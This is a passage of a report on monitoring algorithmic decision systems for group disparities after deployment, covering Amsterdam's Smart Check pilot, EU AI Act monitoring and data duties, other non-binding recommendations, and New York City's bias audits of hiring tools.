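The problem also arises outside lending. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with people who run such systems in banking, financial technology, e-commerce and industry. In three of them, participants described how the system's own actions hid the outcomes they needed. Without outcomes, teams often watch for changes in the inputs or predictions. But Naveed and colleagues point out in the 2026 review that a change in predictions doesn't establish that they have become less accurate.

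### Finding out who belongs to which group

The lender also needs to know who belongs to group B. It can ask people, infer the answer from data it already holds, or have a trusted third party collect the data. The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation examines these options in *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* (2023).

| Method | Likely errors | Privacy risks |
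|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Some people decline or give wrong answers, and those who have faced discrimination may be the least willing to answer | The organisation holds sensitive records that someone could steal or misuse |
| Inference from names or addresses | The guess is wrong for some people, and accuracy depends on the group and place | The organisation creates sensitive data about people who never chose to give it |
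| Trusted third party | People can still decline or give wrong answers | One body holds data about many people, but the organisation may see only the results |

Inferring people's groups can hide part of a gap in outcomes. In the same loan example, the lender approves 75 percent of the 800 applicants from A and 50 percent of the 200 from B. If a method based on names correctly identifies 95 percent of A and 80 percent of B, the people it assigns to B are 160 real members and 40 members of A, and the measured gap shrinks from 25 points to about 19. This assumes that the method's mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions. If the method uses addresses, and the lender more often refuses members of B who live in districts where B is the majority, the measured gap could be too large instead.

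Sometimes the guess is more useful than the truth. If recruiters react to foreign-sounding names, for example, an employer should compare applicants by how their names sound, whatever their actual origin. The Centre would otherwise limit inference mainly to cases where the results identify no individual or no realistic alternative exists. It thinks asking people directly will remain the best option for many organisations, and says British data protection law usually allows this if they take the required steps. (EU law also permits some use of sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions.)

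People seem fairly willing to provide demographic data. In the Centre's 2022 survey, 65 percent said they would be comfortable giving it to the government to check whether services are fair. In other research, 77 percent were not concerned about providing such data when applying for a job. People trusted large technology companies least, which makes third parties attractive, and 65 percent said they would be comfortable with one. Meta has used several outside custodians that do calculations on data without names and return encrypted results. But in June 2023 the Centre knew of no British organisation that offered to collect demographic data for companies that wanted to check their own services.

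### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system for checking welfare applications is one of the best-documented cases of a disparity that changed between testing and use. The system, Smart Check, was meant to select applications for an investigator to examine more closely. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model from the city, which also ran the journalists' tests on its own data and gave them the totals. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project.

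The model used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, sex and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases had deserved investigation, according to the records, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city then ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. These are the results by citizenship:

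| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures are worse for people without Dutch citizenship, and the last is worse for Dutch citizens. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

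To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among past cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to others, and among cases that didn't, it did the reverse. This removed most of the gap by nationality. The city didn't try to correct any other gap, and the gap grew for full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged. Even so, in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and promised close monitoring.

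In 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men. Lighthouse Reports found that applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, a disparity the city had not checked for. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

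Nobody has established why the gaps reversed. A cut-off that was too low could explain the extra flags, but not why they fell on different groups. The applicants may have changed, or the reweighting may have worked differently on new data. Chance may also have played a part. Assuming half the applicants were women, a difference of 22 percent between the sexes would arise by chance about one time in 13 if the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men, and about one time in 70 if it wrongly flagged 25 percent of them.

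Comparing the model's results with caseworkers' results over the same months would have helped, because a change in the applicants would probably have affected both. Accounts differ on whether that was possible. Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the old process during the pilot, while the Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed the same applications.

The monitoring worked as the city had promised. It revealed the problem within months, and the city stopped the pilot in November 2023. By then the project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Caseworkers took over the screening again, although the city had measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals and had not corrected it.

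### How many organisations monitor subgroups?

No good survey covers how teams track disparities once a system is in use, so the best evidence is indirect. In four of Leest and colleagues' seven focus groups, teams recorded information that let them divide their data into subgroups. Their examples were categories such as mobile and desktop users, or heavy users of a service, and none was demographic. The study covered only six organisations, too few to give a reliable percentage, but it suggests that even teams able to compare groups may not compare the ones that discrimination law protects.

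The 2025 literature review covers 136 publications and finds that methods for monitoring accuracy and drift are much more mature than those for monitoring fairness and other aspects of responsible use. The 2026 review covers 94 sources, more than half of them from outside academic publishing, and finds that fairness and the detection of problems in subgroups still receive comparatively little attention. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation and only nine test it in live use.

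Lack of demographic data is part of the reason disparities go untracked. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation reported in 2023 that organisations rarely collect such data to check AI systems for fairness, except in recruitment. The city of Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups more often, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

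## What do data-ethics recommendations and laws require?

Amsterdam chose to monitor Smart Check, while Rotterdam never tested its welfare model for bias. Both cities were largely free to make these choices, because discrimination law mostly prohibits discriminatory outcomes and rarely requires anyone to check for them. Since 2019 several official bodies have recommended more systematic checks, and the European Union will make some of them compulsory from December 2027. None of these rules and recommendations clearly requires a search for harmed groups that no law names, though a few come close.

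### Germany's five levels of oversight

The German government set up the Data Ethics Commission in 2018 and gave it a year to recommend rules for data and algorithms. The commission proposed regulating each system according to its potential for harm, which depends on how likely and how serious the harm is. A system needs more oversight if it affects many people, if its decisions are hard to reverse, or if its operator has a lot of market power.

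| Level | Potential for harm | Proposed oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Only the quality rules that apply to any product |
| 2 | Some | A published risk assessment, information for supervisors, checks after launch |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Possibly approval before launch as well |
| 4 | Serious | Possibly publication of the factors and their weights, and a live connection for supervisors |
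| 5 | Untenable | A partial or complete ban |

A live connection would let a regulator watch a system's decisions as they happen. The commission didn't specify what the regulator should calculate. If the connection also included data on which groups applicants belong to, the regulator could run something like the betting test on a lender's decisions, and would not have to rely on the lender to report a problem.

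The published risk assessment would affect far more systems, since it applies from level 2 upwards. It should cover discrimination even if the system uses no personal data, and explain how the operator measures accuracy, for example through error rates "overall or for certain sub-groups". The commission did not specify which subgroups, so a lender could publish results for men and women and leave out ethnic minorities, though outsiders would notice the omission.

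In Recommendation 53, the commission asks legislators to prevent discrimination based on unprotected group characteristics, including cases that don't count as indirect discrimination. This would include the Dutch drivers who paid more because of a letter in their flat number, if they were otherwise a cross-section of the population. But the recommendation is addressed to legislators, so insurers have nothing to act on until a law exists. The commission's summary of the recommendation also doesn't explain how anyone would discover such a group.

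Another of the commission's proposals would help these drivers more directly. Under it, companies that use personal data to assess an individual's risk would have to show a clear causal relationship between the data and the risk, and the law would limit how far personalised prices can differ from ordinary ones. An insurer may well find that lettered flats correlate with accidents, but would struggle to explain how the letter causes them. The driver wouldn't need to prove a link to ethnicity or any other protected ground.

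### Advice from Britain, UNESCO and Australia

In 2020, Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published a review of bias in algorithmic decisions. The Centre concluded that organisations should actively use data to find and reduce bias, and asked the government to clarify when organisations may collect data on protected characteristics for this purpose. It also recommended that public bodies publish information about algorithms that significantly influence important decisions about individuals.

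The Equality Act also requires British public bodies to consider how their work affects equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by never checking whether its live face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The duty continues as long as a body uses a system, but it covers only the characteristics that the Act protects and sets no schedule for measuring anything.

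UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. It calls for governments and businesses to monitor AI systems at every stage, especially in public services. Its list of grounds of discrimination is open-ended, but it gives no method for identifying groups that the list doesn't cover.

In voluntary guidelines from 2023, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommended that organisations keep monitoring both the system and its surroundings, and use methods that can spot new groups of users whom the system may treat unfairly. A lender that followed this advice might notice applicants from a newly built district, but not customers with a letter in their flat number, who have always been there but whom nobody has thought of as a group.

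### The Council of Europe's recommendation

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, is separate from the EU. Its Committee of Ministers adopted *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on equality and artificial intelligence* on 4 March 2026. The recommendation is the most detailed of the non-binding texts, and sets out what governments should require of the organisations that develop and use AI.

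The recommendation is firmer on some measures than on others. Governments "should" introduce human rights impact assessments, with specific attention to equality, before a system goes into use and repeatedly afterwards. But they should only "strongly encourage" continuous testing and audits. A government could therefore follow the recommendation fully and still let a lender skip continuous testing.

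Under paragraph 27, which is firmer, governments should introduce monitoring obligations to prevent discrimination from recurring. This purpose suggests that the obligations start after someone has established that discrimination took place. They would suit DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency, after 2023, but would have done little for students in the preceding decade, when nobody had compared the results by origin. The paragraph doesn't specify who should monitor, for how long, or what gap would count as a recurrence.

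Some other measures could matter more to victims. Governments should consider giving equality bodies (public agencies that help people who face discrimination) the right to obtain information about AI systems and test them. Governments should also make organisations disclose the criteria behind decisions to the authorities and, where appropriate, to the people affected. If a victim alleges that an organisation took no steps to prevent bias, courts might shift the burden of proof to the organisation. This gives companies a practical reason to measure disparities, because they would find it hard to defend themselves without records.

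The list of grounds is open, since it begins with "such as", and it includes property, state of health, and migrant or refugee status. But the Council of Europe defines discrimination by proxy more narrowly, as relying on seemingly neutral information that correlates with a protected characteristic. Under this definition, a flat number is a proxy only if it correlates with a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. Otherwise, the customer would have to argue that living in a lettered flat is itself a personal characteristic or status, which is about as hard as the argument under Article 14 of the Convention.

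Two provisions could cover groups that the recommendation doesn't list. Paragraph 14.1 encourages governments to support research into "existing and new forms of discrimination". A new form could mean a new group or a new way of harming an established one, such as a face check that fails more often for Black women. Paragraph 12 asks governments to create the conditions for projects that promote equality, which may include finding "previously undetected" biases and patterns of discriminatory outcomes. A subgroup search would fit this description well, but the paragraph gives such work only as an example of what governments could support. The Council of Europe's *Equality and Artificial Intelligence* page describes the recommendation as focusing on sex and gender, racism, and sexual orientation and gender identity, so the established groups will probably get most of the attention.

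The recommendation is not binding, but governments should regularly review their progress and report it to the Committee of Ministers. They need not apply it to AI that directly concerns national security.

### Representative data under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, creates binding duties. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the act's definitions of the two main parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system. A bank that builds and uses its own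 credit-scoring system is both provider and deployer.

Two of the earlier cases would probably escape these rules. The act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance, so it leaves out the flat-number surcharge. The act also defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs. DUO's risk profile probably wouldn't qualify, because it was a formula with points that people had set by hand. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had wanted to avoid this gap by regulating all algorithmic systems, not just AI.

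Article 10 covers the data that providers use to train and test high-risk systems. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. (The Commission's short summary on the same page leaves out "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", which makes the duty look stricter than it is.)

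"Sufficiently representative" could refer to any of the three meanings of "representative" that Chasalow and Levy found in computer science. In the invented town with three groups, a proportional sample of 1,000 people includes 20 from group C. Article 10 sets no number or percentage for deciding whether 20 is sufficient. But the data must suit the system's intended purpose, and a lender can hardly claim that its system is fit to assess people from C if it has too few of their records to measure its errors on them. It is therefore more sensible to read Article 10 as requiring enough records from each group, whatever the group's share of the population. Article 10 also applies to test data, where having too few records from a group often hides a problem.

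Beyond group sizes, the article requires providers to consider what the data are supposed to measure. Doing so might have exposed the flaw in the American health program that used spending as a measure of illness. Providers must also identify gaps in the data and examine them for biases that are likely to harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must pay special attention to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, such as the app that loses users it serves badly.

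The reference to fundamental rights is important for groups that the equality directives don't cover. Discrimination "prohibited under Union law" mostly means discrimination on the directives' closed list of grounds, but fundamental rights include the EU Charter's open-ended ban on discrimination. A provider that discovers a serious bias against such a group therefore can't safely ignore it. It is much less clear whether the provider has to look for such a bias, because Article 10 doesn't prescribe a method of examination.

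### Monitoring high-risk systems in use

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform "throughout their lifetime", according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. Providers must be able to tell from the data whether the systems still meet the act's requirements, and they must follow a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation.

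The article doesn't mention demographic groups, a measure of disparity or an interval between measurements. The better argument is that tracking overall accuracy isn't enough, because the requirements a provider has to keep checking include managing risks to fundamental rights, and a system can fail a small group while its overall accuracy stays high. But a provider could argue that overall accuracy is enough, and a regulator would need to persuade the provider, or a court, that the article requires more.

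The Commission originally had the power to impose a standard monitoring plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the act in July 2026, replaced that power with a duty to publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A hospital supplier and a credit-scoring company can therefore monitor in ways that suit their products, but they may choose measures that make their results hard to compare.

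The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists separate duties for deployers. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and, if they control the input data, make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. The quality of their monitoring depends heavily on the provider's instructions. If these explain how to check for technical faults but not for disparities between groups, a deployer can follow them fully and still miss a disparity.

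A bank that follows EU financial rules on internal governance automatically fulfils the duty to monitor under Article 26. Those rules exist mainly to keep banks financially sound, and wrongly refusing good borrowers from one ethnic group may hardly affect that.

Deployers also have to keep the system's automatic records for an appropriate period of at least six months. That minimum can be too short to detect a disparity. The hospital network in the earlier example needs about 100 weeks of cases from a small ethnic group, and six months of records would cover only about a quarter of that time. It would have to keep the records longer, or at least save its running totals. A lender that waits years to learn who repaid has even more reason to do so.

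A "serious incident" triggers further reports to the authorities. The definition includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful ethnic discrimination can be a serious incident even if nobody suffers physical harm. An unexplained gap for people in lettered flats probably isn't a serious incident, because it is hard to say which obligation it breaches.

Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. These include public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring systems. They must describe the categories of people the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them, and update the assessment if the facts change. The categories need not be protected grounds, so a lender could include people with short credit histories or people in a new district. But deployers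 can list only the groups they think of, and they would not have thought to include people whose flat number contains a letter.

The authorities will see more than the public does. National bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents about a system. Since the 2026 amendments, they have to ask the authority that supervises AI products, which gets the documents from the company if necessary, but they keep any power they have under other laws to ask the company directly. Article 72 doesn't require providers to publish their monitoring results, which is weaker than the risk assessments with subgroup error rates that the German commission wanted.

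### Permission to use sensitive data

EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, even for comparing groups. Data on sex and age do not have this special protection. The AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to use the specially protected data to detect and correct bias. Article 4a, added in the 2026 amendments, extends this permission to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems.

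An organisation may use the data only if this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work. It must replace names with codes or use similar protection, control who sees the data, record why it needed them, and keep them from other parties. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies urged legislators in January 2026 to keep the test of strict necessity, and the final text keeps it.

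These conditions suit a one-off audit better than ongoing monitoring. An organisation that corrects a gap in March and then deletes its data on ethnicity can't check in September whether the gap has come back. It could collect the data again, or argue for keeping it on the grounds that a bias isn't corrected until later measurements confirm it. The ban on access by other parties could also cause problems for the trusted third parties described earlier, and for ten hospitals that want to pool patient records. The hospitals could still share totals that identify nobody.

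Article 4a allows organisations to collect the data they need to look for bias, but the amendment states that it "does not create any obligation" to do so for anyone except the providers of high-risk systems. A company that prefers not to know about a disparity can therefore decline to collect the data. Companies have often cited data protection law as the reason they couldn't compare ethnic groups, but Article 4a has made that reason much weaker since July 2026.

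### Delays and exemptions

Article 4a already applies, but most of the duties it is meant to support do not yet apply. The 2026 amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 10 and 26, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. Article 72 is in a different chapter and has no new date, but there is little to monitor under it until the requirements it covers apply.

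Many existing systems will stay exempt for longer, because the rules apply to a high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling new copies of the same model without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but those used by private lenders and employers have no such deadline.

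This exemption limits the expense of redesigning products already in use, but it is harder to justify for disparities, which can grow under an unchanged rule when the applicants change. A lender could also keep an old system to avoid the new duties. It is unclear whether retraining the same kind of model on newer data counts as a significant change of design, although retraining can widen or narrow disparities.

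### The United States

The United States has no general federal statute that requires companies to monitor AI for disparities, and the federal government has moved away from disparate-impact liability. In April 2025, however, the White House budget office told federal agencies to monitor their own "high-impact" AI for adverse effects, including possible violations of civil rights law.

State and city laws fill some of the gap. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating on a protected ground, and from using postcodes as a proxy for one. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, and courts can consider whether an employer tested for bias. Neither state requires testing, but an employer without test results has less evidence to offer in court.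 New York City does require independent bias audits of some hiring tools.

Colorado passed the first broad state law on the subject in 2024. As originally written, it required deployers of high-risk systems to assess their impact and check them for discrimination every year, and to report any discrimination they found to the state's attorney general. Its list of grounds included limited proficiency in English, which most such lists leave out. Legislators can therefore add a ground without making the list open-ended, but this helps only groups that somebody has already noticed.

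In 2025, before Colorado's law took effect, legislators who couldn't agree on changes postponed it until 30 June 2026. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his order criticised Colorado's by name. The order can't repeal a state law, but it makes the future of Colorado's less certain. Companies in Colorado should check the current text before relying on the 2024 version.

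### How the duties compare

| Instrument | Who monitors | Which groups | How often | Who sees the results | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Ethics Commission, 2019 | Operators; supervisors too at level 4 | "Certain sub-groups" | No interval; possibly continuous at level 4 | The public and supervisors | No |
| UK bias review, 2020 | Organisations that use algorithms | Mainly protected characteristics | No interval | The public, for some information from public bodies | No |
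| UNESCO, 2021 | Governments and businesses | An open list | At every stage | The public, where appropriate | No |
| CSIRO, 2023 | Organisations that use AI | Includes new groups of users | Continuously | No set audience | No |
| Council of Europe, 2026 | Providers and deployers, if governments require it | An open list, plus proxies for protected characteristics | Repeated assessments; continuous testing encouraged | Authorities, and sometimes the people affected | No |
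| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | None named | Throughout the system's life | Authorities | Yes, in practice from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | None named | During use | The provider, and authorities if there is a risk or incident | Yes, from the same dates |
| Colorado, 2024 text | Deployers of high-risk systems | Listed grounds | Yearly | The attorney general, if there is discrimination | Written to bind, but postponed in 2025 |

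The most specific advice about new groups is voluntary, and the binding European duties name no groups. The AI Act therefore doesn't confine monitoring to sex, ethnicity and the other familiar grounds, and a regulator could reasonably ask a provider why it never looked further. But because the Act doesn't name any other groups to check, a provider that compares the familiar groups and a few combinations of them has a good case that it has complied.

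The German commission and the Council of Europe both recognised that automated systems can create unfamiliar kinds of discrimination, but they left the response to governments. Governments don't have the lender's records, so the lender is much better placed to search for such discrimination. The European Commission could close part of this gap without new legislation by including a subgroup search in its monitoring template in 2027, but the template is voluntary, so providers could still choose not to run the search.

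## Do monitoring duties work in practice?

The main European duties don't apply yet, so the best evidence comes from New York City, where employers have had to test some of their hiring software for bias since July 2023. Evidence from places without such a duty provides a rough comparison.

### What New York City requires

Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain the calculation in *Auditing the Audits*. The auditor works out what share of each group the software selects or, if it gives scores, what share of each group scores above the median. A group's impact ratio is its share divided by the highest share of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths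 rule.

The auditor does this for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. Including combinations is useful because it can expose fairness gerrymandering. But the law doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy, and auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

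Comparing the shares of each group that score above the median can hide disparities among the top scorers. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply, and half of each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But suppose the employer interviews only the top 100, with 70 from one group and 30 from the other. The ratio of interview rates, which is what matters to applicants, is then 0.43.

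The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to post a summary of the audit on their websites. At least ten business days before using the tool, they must also tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

### Few employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these documents as a determined job seeker might, for up to half an hour per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

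These figures don't show what share of employers are breaking the law, because nobody outside a company can tell whether the law applies to it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software 40 percent of the weight and two interviewers 30 percent each needs an audit, but it wouldn't if it gave all three equal weight. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

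Some employers seem to be hiding results. In interviews for a related study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to post the results. This can make financial sense, because publishing a low ratio gives plaintiffs evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost far more than the fine for not publishing. That fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

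The city has done little to change this calculation. Enforcement has depended on complaints, but applicants can't complain about software they don't know an employer used. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one.

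Enforcement may become stricter. The city has promised improvements, according to the title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect a more aggressive department with more money and staff, but that warning is about the department's work in general and doesn't establish that hiring software will be a priority.

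### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 audits, all they could find up to November 2024. In 53 percent, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. *Null Compliance* counted individual ratios rather than audits, and found only nine of 386 below 0.8. One audit can contain twenty or more ratios, many for small groups, so it is quite likely to include at least one low ratio even if most are high, and chance could explain some of the low ones.

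Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 percent of white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.9, but another 100 applicants didn't give their race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.45. If it selected them all instead, the ratio would be 1.45. Allowing for such extreme cases, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 percent of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28 percent.

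The law allows audits to use "test data" instead of data on real applicants where an employer has too few records, and 16 percent of the reports did so. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores contain no information about how the tool treats people.

These audits would amount to monitoring if they were repeated every year, but repetition is also inconsistent. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of these appeared to reuse data from the same period. Other employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two.

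### How a tool can pass overall and fail for particular jobs

The law lets auditors pool data from many jobs and many employers. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, quotes the economist Sarah Bana's example of a model that favours one group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it could look like this:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
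|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 350 of 500 (70%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.86 |
| Finance | 150 of 500 (30%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 0.91 |

The pooled ratio is comfortably above 0.8, but a Black applicant for a finance job has only three fifths of a white applicant's chance.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of pattern in real records from pymetrics, a company whose software recommends applicants based on how they play a set of online games. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in pymetrics's database. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

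Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3 percent of white, 56.8 percent of Hispanic, 53.3 percent of Asian and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. Every impact ratio was about 0.9 or higher. The researchers then tested each position that had at least 30 applicants of known race, and counted a gap only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

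About 11 percent of positions had a gap this large against Black applicants, and 5 percent had one against Asian applicants. Because some of these positions were popular, they received 26 percent of all applications from Black people and 15 percent of those from Asian people. If the software had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most successful group for each position, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

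Grouping jobs by occupation was not enough to reveal the problem. The combined ratios fell below the 0.8 threshold only for architecture and engineering. In computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, although one position in six had a significant gap.

These results don't prove that the employers broke the law. A gap can be enough to start an investigation, but the employer might justify it, and Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the work. About 62 percent of applicants didn't report belonging to any of the four groups studied. The study shows that the pooling New York allows in its audits can hide gaps of a kind that employers should look for job by job under American guidelines. But the data end before the city's audits began, so the study doesn't show that any particular published audit was wrong.

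The result also supports checking tools after launch. Racial gaps appeared even though Pymetrics had tried to remove them from each model before employers used it. An earlier study, which Pymetrics funded, had confirmed that the company did this for the seven models examined.

### People rejected everywhere

The same records show that the software rejected some people for every position they applied to, a harm that Local Law 144 doesn't measure. This happened to 10 percent of those who applied to four positions. If each decision were independent, with the average rejection rate of 42 percent, the figure would be about 3 percent. It also happened to 4 percent of those who applied to ten positions, again more than chance would explain.

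One reason is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so a playing style that one model scored low could count against the same person at several employers. Data from an earlier experiment with 108 large American companies, most of which didn't share a screening supplier, showed no such excess.

Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. But applicants who applied only for jobs similar to those they had already sought would need about 25 applications to cut the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

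These applicants may be an algorithmic group, with nothing in common except how they play the games. An audit by race and sex would not find them. Separate audits by each employer would also miss them, because the pattern appears only when someone tracks the same person across employers. The supplier is the obvious choice to do that, but the city places its duties on employers.

### Where nobody has to check

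In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments in ten years of systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard work for Eticas, which carries out such audits and would gain from more demand for them, but the shortage is so large that a few missed reports would hardly matter.

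Their most striking case is a system that gives 3.9 million children in one Latin American country a monthly risk score. Its developers left children aged 16 and 17, and those with no information about their parents, out of both the training and test data, but the system still scores them. Its predictions for these children may be good, but nobody can tell without test data that includes them.

The system's reported accuracy was also misleading. It scored 0.94 on the usual scale from 0.5 to 1, yet it missed 27 percent of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. About 3 children in 1,000 are separated. If the system flags the 5 percent of children it rates at highest risk, it picks out 50 in every 1,000, of whom only about two will be separated. Eticas delivered these findings in March 2020 to the bodies that had commissioned the audit, but they never released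 them, and outsiders do not know whether the authorities fixed anything.

A published audit at least lets others ask questions about a system. In Brazil, Eticas examined Robot Laura, software that warns hospitals when a patient is getting worse. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its predictions of death were correct for 68 percent of the men it flagged and 39 percent of the women. The auditors recommended warning staff and recalibrating the system. In Buenos Aires, court-ordered experts found that someone had used a face recognition system to search for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the list of fugitives it was meant for, and the courts declared the system unconstitutional. The experts were able to find this because the court could demand access. Amnesty International was refused access to an Indian welfare system and couldn't complete its audit.

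Voluntary reporting by AI developers is unlikely to fill the gap. The reports that Reuel and colleagues surveyed are sparse, and they cover general-purpose models before anyone has built them into a product. More detailed reports of this kind still couldn't show how a particular hiring tool or welfare system treats people.

### Has monitoring narrowed a gap?

None of the New York studies can show whether the law reduced discrimination, because no one knows how many tools employers use or what the unpublished audits contain. Meta's June 2022 settlement of a US Justice Department lawsuit provides a better test of continuous monitoring. The department had accused Meta of discriminating in how it delivered housing advertisements, and Meta agreed to build a system that repeatedly compares the people who have seen an advertisement with everyone the advertiser's settings made eligible to see it.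 If the mix of sexes or estimated ethnic groups differs, the system adjusts who sees the advertisement next.

In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets for the end of that year. The difference between the sexes was to be no more than 10 percent for 91.7 percent of housing advertisements, and the difference between estimated ethnic groups was to be no more than 10 percent for 81.0 percent of them. An outside reviewer would check the results, and a court could enforce the agreement until June 2026.

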